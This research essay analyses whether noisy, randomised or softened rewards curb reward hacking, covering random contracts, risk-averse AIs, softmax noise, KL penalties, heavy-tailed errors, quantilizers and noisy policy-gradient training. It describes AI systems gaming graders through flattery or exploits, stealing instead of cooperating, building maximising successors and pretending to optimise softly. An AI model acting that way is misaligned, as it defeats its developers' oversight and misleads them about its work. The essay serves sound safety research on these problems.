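The coin toss does best when the worker's preference is weak, its risk aversion is high, the employer badly needs balance, and the measurement errors are small or highly correlated. In some extreme cases, such as a near-zero preference, the employer does nearly as well as if it knew the worker's type. AI developers do not pay a salary when they assign rewards, so the cost of compensation may not matter to them. But a reward based on a single measure would still be noisier.

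Random weights can also fail if the measures are pass or fail. Ederer and colleagues point out that the coin toss would not balance effort in a 2001 model by MacDonald and Marx, where each task either succeeds or fails. Suppose a grader picks one of two tests at random and awards 1 point for a pass and 0 for a fail. The agent's chance of a point is the average of its chances of passing the two tests. Any agent that prefers 1 point to 0 wants to maximise that average, however much it dislikes risk. It therefore has no reason to prefer a 50% chance on each test to a 100% chance on one and none on the other. Many automatic graders for software work award points this way, so the restriction could matter in practice.

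### Ten hours of an AI system's work

The argument is easy to transfer to an AI system that divides its time. Suppose an AI has ten hours to write a report, and spends a hours on accuracy, c hours on clarity and f hours on flattering the reader. The designers want a report that is both accurate and clear, and dislike flattery:

V = √(ac) − f

After the report is submitted, the designers toss a fair coin to decide whether to grade accuracy or clarity. The reward is 3.3a if they grade accuracy and 3c if they grade clarity, where a and c are the hours spent on each. Both graders also add s points for each hour of flattery, so they share the flaw of rewarding it. The designers meant the two qualities to count equally, and do not know that an hour spent on accuracy raises the score by 10% more than an hour spent on clarity.

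If s = 1, the average reward is 1.65a + 1.5c + f. A risk-neutral agent spends all ten hours on accuracy and writes an unreadable report worth V = 0. An agent that maximises the expected logarithm of its reward is risk-averse, because each extra point adds less to the logarithm than the one before. It avoids any plan that might earn nothing and splits its time equally, so V = 5.

The benefit disappears if flattery pays more:

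| Points per hour of flattery (s) | Risk-neutral agent | V | Agent maximising expected log reward | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 hours on accuracy | 0 | 5 hours each on accuracy and clarity | 5 |
| 1.6 | 10 hours on accuracy | 0 | about 9.7 hours on flattery, 0.3 on accuracy | −9.7 |
| 2 | 10 hours on flattery | −10 | 10 hours on flattery | −10 |

At s = 2, both agents choose flattery, because it has the highest average reward and also carries no risk.

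At s = 1.6, risk aversion makes the result much worse. Ten hours of flattery earn a certain 16 points. Ten hours on accuracy earn 33 or 0, which averages 16.5, so the risk-neutral agent prefers accuracy. The risk-averse agent rules that out as too risky and compares flattery with the balanced plan, which earns 16.5 or 15. By expected log reward, the balanced plan is equivalent to a certain 15.7 points, so the agent chooses flattery. It switches to flattery once s exceeds about 1.57, compared with 1.65 for the risk-neutral agent.

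Random weights therefore discourage lopsided effort, but they can make a shared flaw more attractive. Whether they help overall depends on how many flaws the developer's graders share, and on whether the graders measure every legitimate quality. In this example there are only two such qualities and the graders measure both, but an AI that neglected a third, such as originality, would lose nothing under either grader.

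### Whether AI systems are risk-averse

Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts a system towards whatever earns the highest average reward, so it does not favour risk aversion. In the example with s = 1, the balanced plan averages 15.75, while accuracy alone averages 16.5. A system that was risk-averse when training began would tend to lose that aversion, at least in tasks like this one. The argument for random weights is more promising for a system that already has a settled aversion to risk and thinks about how people will grade its work.

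Evidence from people may not carry over to AI systems. González-Jiménez (2024) notes that people tend to overweight small probabilities and underweight medium and large ones, and that employers can exploit this with lottery-like pay. A random contract could thus succeed with human workers for reasons unrelated to the argument above. An AI system might not share those distortions, or might have different ones.

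Developers could try to create the aversion deliberately. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), published by the research organisation Forethought, proposes training AIs to be risk-averse about resources such as money and computing power. The purpose is to make it cheap to buy the cooperation of an AI with bad goals. The essay's running example is an AI with utility

u(w) = 1 − exp(−0.01w)

where w is its wealth in dollars. This AI would take a 51% chance of about $394 over a 50% chance of owning the universe, so a modest and fairly reliable payment could persuade it not to rebel.

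This is constant absolute risk aversion, the kind Ederer and colleagues give their worker. Suppose the AI in the ten-hour example writes 100 reports, with a separate coin toss for each, and learns the results at the end. An agent with constant absolute risk aversion would make the same choice on each report however many there were. An agent that maximises the expected logarithm of its *total* reward would instead put practically all its time into accuracy, because good and bad tosses would largely cancel out. With most other kinds of risk aversion, redrawing the weights more often would therefore weaken the effect the designers were relying on. They could avoid this by using one toss for all 100 reports, provided the agent could not learn the result partway through.

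Some evidence suggests that training can produce risk-averse choices. *Risk-Averse AIs* cites a 2025 experiment by Betley and colleagues in which a single pass over 32 examples made GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, choose cautiously between gambles and describe itself as risk-averse. The essay also reports initial experiments by Zhang and colleagues (2026) in which risk aversion learned at low stakes carried over substantially, though imperfectly, to astronomically high ones. Neither result establishes how a model would divide its effort if it did not know which qualities a grader would reward. The essay also recommends that AI companies begin by measuring how risk-averse their current models are, which suggests that risk aversion can't be assumed.

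An AI that is risk-averse about money also need not be risk-averse about scores. *Risk-Averse AIs* warns of the converse problem, that an AI could be risk-averse about points its developers control but close to risk-neutral about resources. The effect of random weights depends on the AI's attitude to risk in the reward itself. One training method the essay proposes, *payment-augmented reinforcement learning*, would deliberately make the AI risk-neutral about reward. Developers would pay the AI real resources according to its reward, using a formula that makes its expected utility increase linearly with its expected reward. The AI would be cautious about money but still seek the highest average reward, so random weights would not affect it.

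According to the essay, hedge funds design bonuses so that risk-averse traders are closer to risk-neutral with the fund's money. An AI company would likewise want its systems to take worthwhile risks on its behalf. But the closer to risk-neutral it made them, the less it could use random weights to discourage gaming.

Making an AI more risk-averse has other drawbacks. In one of the essay's examples, an AI can either cooperate for a 51% chance of $394 or try to steal $10 with a 99% chance of success. With the utility function above, it cooperates. If it were ten times as risk-averse, it would steal, for much the same reason that the cautious agent chose flattery at s = 1.6. The essay also acknowledges that a risk-averse AI might disobey instructions that slightly raise the chance of a catastrophe, and that the training might bring out unwanted character traits. It adds that cheating on tasks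 is compatible in principle with risk aversion. This helps the essay's own plan, because accidental rewards for cheating need not undo the training, but it is a limitation for a plan to prevent reward hacking.

### Balance without the noise

The employer would not need the coin toss if it could use any pay rule. Ederer and colleagues concede this in a footnote, extending a 1983 argument by Grossman and Hart. For any pair of measured results, the coin toss gives the worker a gamble between two payments. The employer could instead guarantee, for those results, the payment that the worker values as much as the gamble. The worker's incentives would stay the same, and the employer would pay less on average because a risk-averse worker accepts less than the gamble's average payment to avoid the risk.

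Ederer and colleagues still prefer the coin toss on practical grounds. The fixed rule would be complicated to write down and hard for workers to understand, whereas two linear rules and a coin are simple. They cite an experiment by Abeler and Jäger (2015), in which people chose effort levels further from the most profitable one when their incentives were complex than when they were simple. This defence is reasonable for a contract with a person but seems much weaker for an AI. A training program can calculate a complicated reward as easily as a simple one, and the AI does not have to read the formula to adapt to it.

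In the ten-hour example, the certain reward that the log-maximising agent values as much as the coin toss is

√[(3.3a + sf)(3c + sf)]

This objective is concave, meaning that it has diminishing returns and favours a mixture over extremes. If designers use it as a fixed reward with s = 1, the best plan is again five hours each on accuracy and clarity. A risk-neutral agent now chooses that plan too, because the reward itself favours balance and the agent no longer needs to be risk-averse. The same effect made Stuart Armstrong's agent spread its budget. There is also no coin toss whose result the agent could discover in advance or tamper with.

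The fixed reward ranks every plan exactly as the log-maximising agent did, so it doesn't correct the shared flaw and still leads to flattery at s = 1.6 and s = 2. To correct it, designers would have to remove the flattery bonus, either by improving the graders or by measuring flattery and subtracting it.

Another concave option is to use the lower of the two scores. With s = 1, this gives about 4.8 hours on accuracy and 5.2 on clarity, and V is almost exactly 5. In an earlier version of their paper, Ederer and colleagues considered a similar scheme for human workers, in which the employer looks at both measures before choosing a pay rule. The more a worker concentrates on one task, the less likely the employer is to choose the rule that favours it. They found that this produced more balanced effort than the coin toss and exposed the worker to less risk.

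Random draws still have one practical advantage because they can reduce grading. The fixed reward above needs both an accuracy score and a clarity score for every report. Checking accuracy might take an expert several hours, and the designers may only be able to make one check per report. Ederer and colleagues extend their model to jobs with many tasks, where the employer picks a few at random to measure and reward. Rewarding fewer tasks makes a risk-averse worker's effort more balanced, but makes pay more sensitive to measurement errors.

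For an AI in training, designers can combine random checks with a concave reward. They could pick one quality at random for each report and use the logarithm of its score as the reward. Over many reports, the average reward for a given plan would be

½ ln(3.3a + sf) + ½ ln(3c + sf)

With s = 1, a risk-neutral agent maximises this by splitting its time equally. The designers have to take the logarithm before averaging. If they average the raw scores first, the objective is again 1.65a + 1.5c + f, and the agent spends all ten hours on accuracy. The balance therefore comes from the logarithm, while the random draw saves the designers half of the grading. They would also have to add a small constant to the scores, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity and a single zero would outweigh all the other scores.

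A concave reward must have roughly the right shape. The square root and the logarithm work here because the designers want accuracy and clarity in similar amounts. If they mostly wanted accuracy, an equal split would waste time on clarity. The coin toss has the same weakness, because someone has to choose its odds and the two pay rules. Ederer and colleagues give a reason to be wary of elaborate fixed rules. They quote Holmström and Milgrom's warning that a finely tuned pay scheme can perform badly if its assumptions are slightly off. That warning is about schemes that depend on precise knowledge of the worker's preferences. Designers need to know a system's attitude to risk if they rely on random weights, but not if they train it on a simple concave reward.

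## Objectives drawn and seen before each choice

Noise changes even a risk-neutral agent's behaviour if the agent sees the noise before it chooses. The averaging argument no longer applies, because the agent compares the noisy scores themselves and picks the option with the highest. Suppose it has two honest options that score 10 and 12, and an exploit that scores 30 but is worthless to the designers. If each option gets its own random bonus or penalty, an honest option will sometimes score highest. The agent still maximises the objective it sees, but it is only a soft maximiser of U.

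### How much noise it takes

The mathematics is simplest with Gumbel noise, which has a single peak like a normal distribution but a longer right tail. Gumbel noise of scale β falls below x with probability exp(−e^(−x/β)), and its standard deviation is about 1.28β.

Let w(a) = exp(U(a)/β), and let W be the sum of w over all the options. The noisy score of option a is below x with probability exp(−w(a)·e^(−x/β)). Multiplying these probabilities together gives exp(−W·e^(−x/β)), the probability that every option scores below x. The probability that a comes first is the density of a's noisy score at x, times the probability that all the others are below x, added up over every x:

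P(a) = ∫ w(a)·(1/β)·e^(−x/β)·exp(−W·e^(−x/β)) dx = w(a)/W

So P(a) is proportional to exp(U(a)/β), a rule called softmax. *A Review of the Gumbel-max Trick and its Extensions* (2021) describes how programmers use this result to draw random samples. Normal noise has no such simple formula, according to *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024), but it spreads probability across the actions in a similar way.

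The table applies the formula to the three options. The last column assumes that the honest options are worth what they score.

| Noise scale β | Chooses 10 | Chooses 12 | Chooses the exploit | Average value to designers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2% | 3% | 96% | 0.5 |
| 10 | 10% | 13% | 77% | 2.6 |
| 27 | 24% | 26% | 50% | 5.5 |
| 100 | 31% | 31% | 38% | 6.9 |

At β = 10, the noise has a standard deviation of about 13 points, and the agent still chooses the exploit 77% of the time. Reducing that to 50% takes a β of about 27, but by then the agent barely prefers 12 to 10, and the noise has destroyed nearly all the useful information in the score. More noise can't eliminate the problem, because softmax never makes the exploit less likely than an honest option. The best the designers can do here is to ignore the score and pick at random, which averages 7.3.

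Noise works better when honest options greatly outnumber exploits. With β = 10 and about 730 honest options that score 10, the agent chooses the exploit only 1% of the time. But adding honest options helps slowly, because the agent still chooses an exploit half the time if the exploit scores β·ln n points more than each of n equally good honest options. Even a million honest options offset a lead of only about 14β.

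The count also depends on what the agent treats as a separate option. If the agent can write ten versions of the exploit, and each gets its own noise, the exploit has ten chances of a favourable draw. At β = 27, this raises the exploit's share from 50% to 91%.

A small chance per decision also adds up. If the agent draws fresh noise for each decision and has a 1% chance of choosing the exploit each time, it has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of choosing it at least once in 100 decisions. The designers could instead draw the noise once and keep it for all 100 decisions. The agent would then have a 99% chance of never choosing the exploit and a 1% chance of choosing it every time. The average number of exploits is one in both cases, so keeping the same noise is safer only if a single exploit does most of the damage.

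### The same behaviour from a penalty

Designers can get softmax behaviour without adding noise to the objective. They can reward the agent for being unpredictable, as measured by entropy, H(P) = −Σ P(a) ln P(a), which is highest when all options are equally likely. For any choice of probabilities P,

E[U] + β·H(P) = β·ln W − β·KL(P‖S)

where S is the softmax rule. KL(P‖S), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far P is from S. It is the average of ln(P(a)/S(a)) under P, and it is zero only when the two are identical. The left-hand side is therefore largest when the agent follows softmax.

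AI developers often use a closely related penalty. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they start with a trained language model and maximise E[U] − β·KL(P‖P₀), where P₀ is the starting model's behaviour. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) describes this objective as common to many reinforcement learning methods. The solution to this objective is P(a) ∝ P₀(a)·exp(U(a)/β). An agent would behave exactly the same way if it added β·ln P₀(a) and Gumbel noise to each score and took the highest. So a developer who already uses a KL penalty gains nothing new from this kind of Gumbel noise.

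The connection between noise and convex penalties is fairly general. *Online Linear Optimization via Smoothing* (Abernethy, Lee and colleagues, 2014) shows that both smooth an abrupt choice of the maximum. A theorem in *Decision-Focused Learning for Multistage Stochastic Programs* (2026) gives conditions under which noise, on average, has exactly the effect of some convex penalty. However, some convex penalties have no exact noise equivalent. *On the Optimality of Perturbations in Stochastic and Adversarial Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2019) reports that Gumbel noise exactly matches the ordinary entropy penalty, but no noise exactly matches a variant, Tsallis entropy.

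Adding noise to scores works well against opponents in online learning, where a learner chooses an action in each round and then sees the reward for each action. Follow-the-perturbed-leader adds noise to each action's total reward so far and chooses the action with the highest result, so an opponent cannot be sure what the learner will do. Without the noise, an opponent could predict the choice and give that action no reward each time. *Beyond the Hazard Rate* (2017) traces the method to work by Hannan in 1957 and by Kalai and Vempala in 2005. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) proves that the learner's total reward stays close to that of the best single action.

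That guarantee applies to the learner's measured payoff, which corresponds to U, so it does not prove that noise defeats gaming. In these models, the opponent sets the payoff of each action, and that payoff is the learner's true goal. With a flawed grader, the payoff is wrong. If the exploit has the highest payoff in every round, it is the best single action, and a learner with this guarantee will end up choosing it nearly all the time.

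### The cost when the proxy is harmless

Noise also does harm when there is no exploit to prevent. Suppose an agent picks, from 1,000 options, the one that scores highest on a proxy U = V + X, where V and the error X are independent standard normals. This is the mild, regressional kind of failure, in which a higher U still means a higher V on average.

The best of 1,000 standard normal draws averages 3.24. U has a standard deviation of √2, so the best U averages about 4.58. On average, half of that is V, or 2.29. If the designers add another standard normal error to each score, the standard deviation rises to √3 and the best noisy score averages 5.61, but only a third of that is V, so expected V falls to 1.87.

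An agent could get the same 1.87 from about 150 options without the extra noise, so the noise wastes most of the search. The noise also reduces V and the original error in the same proportion, because it does not distinguish between them.

### Errors with heavy tails

The case for softening is stronger when the error has a heavy tail, since selecting harder on U can then stop raising V at all. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, study best-of-N selection, in which a language model writes N answers and a reward model picks one. They assume that the true value has an upper limit and that the error is independent of it. As N grows, the result depends on how quickly the error's tail thins out:

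- With normal errors, the expected value of the chosen answer keeps rising towards the maximum.
- With Laplace errors, whose tail shrinks by a constant factor for each extra point, it levels off.
- With heavier tails, such as those of Student's t-distribution, it eventually falls back to the average of a randomly chosen answer.

Their formula also gives the effect of added noise. Suppose half of the answers are right (V = 1) and half are wrong (V = 0). The share of chosen answers that are right tends to e^λ/(1 + e^λ), where λ is the rate at which the tail of the total error thins out. λ is infinite for normal errors, 1 for Laplace errors of scale 1, and 0 for heavy-tailed errors. The slowest rate in a sum of errors determines λ, so adding Gumbel noise of scale 2, which has an exponential right tail with a rate of 1/2, makes λ at most 1/2.

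| Error in the proxy | Share right as N grows, no added noise | Share right with Gumbel noise of scale 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 100% | 62% |
| Laplace, scale 1 | 73% | 62% |
| Student's t | 50% | 50% |

Adding independent noise never raises these limits, because it can't make the tail of the total error thinner. With normal errors, the noise creates a limit where there was none.

For a fixed number of options, noise can help a little. Suppose one of the 1,000 options in the earlier example is a glitch that scores 20 and has V = 0. An agent that takes the highest score always picks the glitch. Gumbel noise at the best scale, about 3.65, cuts the chance of picking it to 18% and raises expected V to 0.22. But the agent would do better to take the highest-scoring of ten options chosen at random. The chance that those ten include the glitch is only 1%, and expected V is 1.08.

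A KL penalty can also fail when the starting model's scores have a heavy tail. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that in this case a policy can achieve an arbitrarily high average score while keeping its KL divergence from the starting model arbitrarily close to zero. It does this by behaving normally almost all the time and very occasionally producing an output with an enormous score.

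For example, suppose the starting model's score exceeds t with probability 1/t³. A policy can raise its average score by about 10 points by scoring 1,000 on 1% of its outputs, with a KL divergence from the starting model of about 0.15. It can get the same 10 points by scoring a million on one output in 100,000, with a divergence of only about 0.0003. More extreme exploits therefore need less divergence for the same gain. If the high scores come from error, the policy is worth no more to its designers than the starting model.

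Kwa and colleagues don't claim that training will necessarily find such a policy, and the scores of two open reward models they tested looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for strings that would get unusually high scores from one of the models. Producing the best string they found 1% of the time would have raised the average score by only about 0.026, with a KL divergence of about 13. They add that they could not search every possible string and that future reward models might have heavier tails.

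Gui and colleagues found a similar pattern in real answers. In public data with 32 answers per prompt, failures caused by the highest scores were rare and all occurred in code generation. One reward model also failed on maths problems when the researchers hid the question from it. Accuracy peaked when the model chose the best of 4 answers and was about 6 percentage points lower when it chose the best of 256.

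Light tails are only reassuring if the error is independent of the value, which Kwa and colleagues think is probably not true in practice. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) shows that best-of-N can deteriorate even with normally distributed scores, if wrong answers have more variable scores than right ones. If μ is the average score and σ the standard deviation of right (c) and wrong (w) answers, the wrong answers catch up at roughly

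n* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)²/(2(σ_w − σ_c)²)]

Suppose right answers score 1 point higher on average than wrong ones, and the standard deviation is 1 for right answers and 1.5 for wrong ones. Then n* is about 7. Adding noise helps here because it makes the two spreads more alike. Normal noise with a standard deviation of 2 raises n* to about 1,300, but it also lowers the chance that a right answer outscores a wrong one in a single pair from 71% to 62%. An agent that has to choose from hundreds of answers may do better with the noise, but choosing from just a few answers without noise would be better still.

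### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor designed the quantilizer to limit exploitation without depending on the size of the scores. She was a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI safety, and presented the idea at a workshop in 2016. A quantilizer works in three steps:

1. The designers choose a base distribution, which says how likely each action would be if the agent were not optimising. It might be a model of what a person would do.
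2. The agent ranks the actions by expected score.
3. It picks at random, in proportion to the base distribution, from the actions that make up the top fraction q.

When q = 1, the agent imitates the base distribution, and as q approaches zero it becomes a maximiser. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), an announcement of Taylor's work, describes the result as a compromise between a human and a maximiser.

The agent discards the bottom of the distribution and scales up the rest, so no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before. Let c(a) ≥ 0 be the harm an action does that the score leaves out. Then

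Σ P(a)·c(a) ≤ (1/q)·Σ P₀(a)·c(a)

so the expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. If people would cause a catastrophe once in a million decisions, an agent that picks from the top 1% causes one at most once in 10,000 decisions. Over 100 decisions its chance of a catastrophe is at most about 1%. Taylor also showed that, among strategies that keep the expected harm this low, none achieves a higher expected score.

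The glitch example illustrates the difference:

| Rule | Chance of picking the glitch | Expected V |
|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 100% | 0 |
| Best scale of Gumbel noise | 18% | 0.22 |
| Quantilizer, top 10% | 1% | 1.23 |
| Quantilizer, top 1% | 10% | 1.70 |

If the glitch scored 200 instead of 20, the quantilizer would behave the same, because it uses only the ranking. The noise would need to be about ten times as large, and even at the best noise scale the expected V would be only about 0.02.

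Noise on the objective therefore gives no bound like 1/q when scores are unbounded. Softmax multiplies an action's probability by up to exp(R/β), where R is the gap between the highest and lowest possible scores. If the designers knew R, they could keep this factor below 100 by setting β to at least R/4.6. If R has no limit, no choice of β bounds the factor. An action that people would take once in a million decisions becomes about as likely as all the others combined if it scores roughly 14β more than they do.

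Designers could cap the scores, but this can distort the objective. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading agent with a capped reward, which would have no incentive to seek very large gains or avoid very large losses.

In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) replace the KL penalty with Rényi divergence, a family of measures that can give more weight to large increases in probability. The most extreme member is the logarithm of the largest such increase, which a quantilizer keeps below ln(1/q). They prove that limiting Rényi divergence controls the reward even under heavy tails. In their experiments, the stricter versions also kept the proxy closer to the true reward than KL did.

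The quantilizer's guarantee requires the omitted part of the value to be a harm, or at least to have an upper limit. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, proves that if that part could be arbitrarily good as well as arbitrarily bad, only pure imitation has any guarantee. The base distribution might be acceptable on average only because very good actions offset very bad ones, and a quantilizer could pick the bad actions without the good ones.

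Carey also tested approximate quantilizers on three simulated tasks with misleading scores: making a one-legged robot hop forward, driving a car up a hill, and playing pinball. In the hopping task, the score measured how far the robot leaned forward. The theoretical guarantee applied only to pinball. The results are better evidence against hard maximising than for quantilizing. Agents trained to maximise the misleading score did worse than the quantilizers on the true task in all three cases. But compared with simple imitation, a quantilizer that copied the top 1% of demonstrations did substantially better only at hopping, and quantilizers did somewhat worse on the other two tasks.

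Long sequences of actions weaken the bound. If an agent picks separately from the top 10% at each of 100 steps, it can make a particular sequence up to 10¹⁰⁰ times as likely as in the base distribution. Ranking whole plans keeps the factor at 10, but there are far more plans than single actions to rank.

A quantilizer might also build a successor that maximises. MIRI thinks it can avoid this if handing over to a maximiser is very unlikely under the base distribution. *Embedded Agency* is more doubtful, arguing that a quantilizer has no particular reason to preserve its own method when it improves itself. These views are compatible, because the bound limits a rare action to at most 1/q times its probability under the base distribution but does not rule it out. An agent that makes many decisions would need a base distribution in which such a handover is extremely rare.

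### Choosing how soft to be

*Embedded Agency* also asks how designers should choose q and where a trustworthy base distribution would come from. Lowering q seems to improve performance while increasing the risk, possibly until a sudden failure. In *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger*, Gillen proposes setting the softness according to how well the designers know the objective. Random choice makes an agent less useful, so he wants the agent to optimise as hard as the evidence about its proxy allows.

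The evidence would come from a test on ordinary behaviour. Designers could compare the proxy with people's judgements on examples they had not used in training, and calculate an upper limit on its average error. Suppose the average gap between U and V is at most e when actions come from the base distribution. A quantilizer makes no action more than 1/q times as likely, so its own average gap is at most e/q. That gives

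E[V] ≥ E[U] − e/q

A smaller q raises the first term on the right but also raises the allowance for error. If the scores follow a standard normal distribution under the base distribution, the best compromise is:

| Limit on average error, e | Best q | Guaranteed average V |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 18% | 0.9 |
| 0.01 | 2.6% | 1.9 |
| 0.001 | 0.33% | 2.7 |

With a tenfold better proxy, the agent can safely be much more selective. If designers used q = 2.6% when the error limit was really 0.1, the guarantee would drop to about −1.5. The formula also works for heavy-tailed errors, provided their average size is finite, since it makes no other assumption about their shape.

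Taylor had already proved a version of this result for the average gap, and in that case the best rule is always a quantilizer. Gillen's version describes the proxy as a probability distribution over possible objectives. The agent chooses the policy with the best guaranteed result across all objectives consistent with the error limit. In his small simulations, which used an error limit he had made up, the chosen policy was often a quantilizer, but sometimes it also avoided the very highest-scoring options because the estimates there were too uncertain.

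A commenter on Gillen's essay objected that nearly every sensible penalty is the best response to some set of possible errors, so designers need to ask which set matches the errors they expect. A KL penalty, for example, protects against errors whose exponential average stays small. That average is infinite if the proxy's overestimates of value have a heavy tail, which fits Kwa and colleagues' result. A limit on the plain average error is much easier to satisfy, and designers can estimate that average from examples.

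Gillen accepts that his method has serious limits. Error measured on ordinary behaviour is weak evidence about situations that never occur in the test data, and people can label only the outcomes they can evaluate. The method allows little optimisation until the objective is known very accurately, which will tempt developers to bypass it. He also warns that a model trained to optimise softly might only pretend to do so.

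## Noisy rewards in training

Noisy rewards can affect a system that is still learning, but would not change the choice of an agent that already knows every plan's average reward. A model in training must learn which answers score well from a limited number of scores. If those scores are noisy enough, training might end before the model finds the flaw in its grader.

### What noise does to an update

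Most reinforcement learning on language models uses some form of policy gradient. The model writes an answer a, which it had probability π(a) of writing, and receives a reward R. The training program then changes the model's parameters by a small multiple of

(R − b)·∇log π(a)

Here ∇log π(*a*) is the direction that makes answer *a* more likely, and *b* is a baseline, often the average reward of several answers to the same question. Training makes answers that score above the baseline more likely and those below it less likely.

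Adding noise ε to the reward for answer a adds ε·∇log π(a) to the update. If the noise averages zero for every answer, this extra term also averages zero, and the expected update stays the same. The variance of the update rises by σ²·E‖∇log π(a)‖², where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. In *ReDit*, Wei, Yu and colleagues (2025) prove both results for normally distributed noise.

Suppose a model is equally likely to give a right answer, which earns 1, or a wrong one, which earns 0, and a single parameter sets the log-odds of the right answer. With a baseline of 0.5, every update raises the log-odds by 0.25 times the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the model. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the reward gives each update a random push with a standard deviation of 0.5 times the learning rate, so about 31% of updates go the wrong way. Averaging the updates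 from 100 answers reduces that standard deviation to 0.05 times the learning rate, and the model almost certainly moves in the right direction.

The extra variance has no benefit in the basic theory. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, consider a grader that estimates the probability that a person would prefer the model's answer to a reference answer. If that probability is 70%, the program could award 1 point with a 70% chance and nothing otherwise, or always award 0.7. The expected update is the same either way, but Fu and colleagues prove that the fixed award gives the lowest variance of any reward with that average.

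The effect also depends on how the program draws the noise. If it adds the same random number to every answer to a question, the number shifts the baseline equally and cancels out. If it draws a number for each possible answer and reuses it whenever that answer comes up, the noise never averages out. It becomes a new flaw in the grader, and the model learns to give the answers that drew high numbers.

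### When the program rescales the rewards

Many developers use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which collects a group of answers to each question, subtracts the group's average reward and divides by its standard deviation. Noise increases that standard deviation, so the division shrinks the real differences between answers. If the rewards have a standard deviation of s before the noise, the signal shrinks to roughly

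s/√(s² + σ²)

of its former size. When half the answers earn 1 and half earn 0, s is 0.5. Noise of 0.5 then leaves 71% of the signal, and noise of 5 leaves 10%. This is much like lowering the learning rate, which designers could do directly without making the updates noisier. Adam, a widely used training algorithm, has a similar effect because it divides each update by the typical size of recent ones.

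Noise shrinks the signal most when successes are rare. If only one of 16 answers earns a point, s is about 0.24, and the successful answer gets a rescaled reward of about 3.9. Noise of 0.5 cuts that to about 1.7, or 44% of its former size. This could slow the spread of an exploit that a model has just found, but it would slow that of a newly found correct method by the same amount.

If every answer in a group earns the same reward, the model normally learns nothing from that question. Noise makes the rewards differ, and dividing by their standard deviation scales up the differences, however small they are. The question then produces a full-sized update in a random direction.

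### Hiding a flaw among noisy scores

Noise can delay the discovery of an exploit by making its advantage hard to detect. To compare two options whose average rewards differ by δ, a statistician needs about

15.7 × (σ/δ)²

scores for each. The constant is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², for a two-sided test at the 5% level that finds a real difference 80% of the time.

| Difference in average reward | Scores per option, noise of 1 | Scores per option, noise of 10 |
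|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,570 | 157,000 |
| 1 | 16 | 1,570 |

The arithmetic behind significance tests also applies to training. Over n updates, the real signal grows in proportion to n and the noise only in proportion to √n, so the signal starts to exceed the noise when n is around (σ/δ)².

The noise hides desired improvements as well as it hides exploits of the same size, and a more valuable exploit is still easier to find. At a noise level of 10, a desired improvement that adds 0.1 to the reward takes 157,000 scores to detect, while an exploit that adds 1 takes a hundredth as many. Exploits that guarantee full marks often raise the reward more than a modest gain in skill does, and in those cases the noise hides the gain in skill more than the exploit.

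Noise is more useful against exploits that the model rarely tries. Suppose one answer in 10,000 uses an exploit worth 1 point. The model would need about 160,000 answers to collect the 16 examples required to learn the exploit with noise of 1, and about 16 million to collect the 1,570 required with noise of 10. A training run might well end between those two figures, and the higher noise would then keep the model from learning the exploit. It would also keep the model from learning any honest method that was equally rare and no more valuable. Stopping the training earlier, which Sohl-Dickstein rates as the most effective remedy for overfitting, would protect against the same exploit and use less computing power.

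To hide exploits selectively, designers would have to change how much each option gains. Fu and colleagues do this without adding noise. They pass the reward model's score r through an S-shaped curve,

1/(1 + exp(−(r − r₀)))

where r₀ is the score of a reference answer. Suppose r₀ is 0, an honest improvement raises the score from 0 to 2, and an exploit raises it to 10. In raw scores, the exploit's lead over the honest answer is four times the honest gain, so it takes a sixteenth as many samples to detect. The curve turns the three scores into 0.5, 0.88 and almost exactly 1. The exploit's lead is now 0.12 and the honest gain 0.38, so the lead takes about ten times as many samples to detect as the honest gain, at any noise level.

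The exploit still has the highest reward, so this only delays the problem. Fu and colleagues accept that hacking is unavoidable if training goes on long enough, and see the benefit as a longer period in which developers can safely stop. They measured hacking by comparing the reward model's scores with the trained model's win rate, which is how often another language model preferred its answers to the starting model's. In ordinary training of Gemma2-2B, a small Google model, the scores kept rising while the win rate fell. The S-shaped reward gave the highest final win rate of the methods they compared.

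### The reusable holdout

Noise comes with a formal guarantee against overfitting in one setting, the repeated use of a holdout set. A holdout set is data that researchers keep out of training so they can check a model on it. If they repeatedly adjust the model in response to the checks, they gradually fit it to the holdout set too, and the checks start to overestimate how well it performs on new data.

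Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, prevent this by putting a program called Thresholdout between the researcher and the holdout data. It works as follows:

1. The researcher submits a function that gives each example a value between 0 and 1, such as 1 if a model labels it correctly and 0 if not.
2. The program compares the function's average on the training data with its average on the holdout data.
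3. If the gap is smaller than a slightly random threshold, the program returns the training average, which the researcher could have worked out anyway.
4. If the gap is larger, the program returns the holdout average plus random noise, and deducts one from a fixed budget. It stops answering when the budget runs out.

The noise makes the program's answers depend very little on any single holdout example, a property called differential privacy, so the researcher can't learn enough about the holdout set's accidental features to exploit them. Dwork and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every answer is close to the true average, as long as the holdout set is large enough and the budget covers the functions that overfit. The total number of functions can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout set.

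The constants in the proof are very conservative. To keep the error within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence for 1,000 functions, fewer than ten of which overfit, the formula requires a holdout set of about 69 million examples. Dwork and colleagues did not intend these values for direct use, and their experiment needed far less data. They generated 10,000 training and 10,000 holdout examples with random labels, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. A researcher who chose 500 features by checking them against both sets would have seen a holdout accuracy of over 63%. With Thresholdout, the reported accuracy was within about 4 percentage points of the true value.

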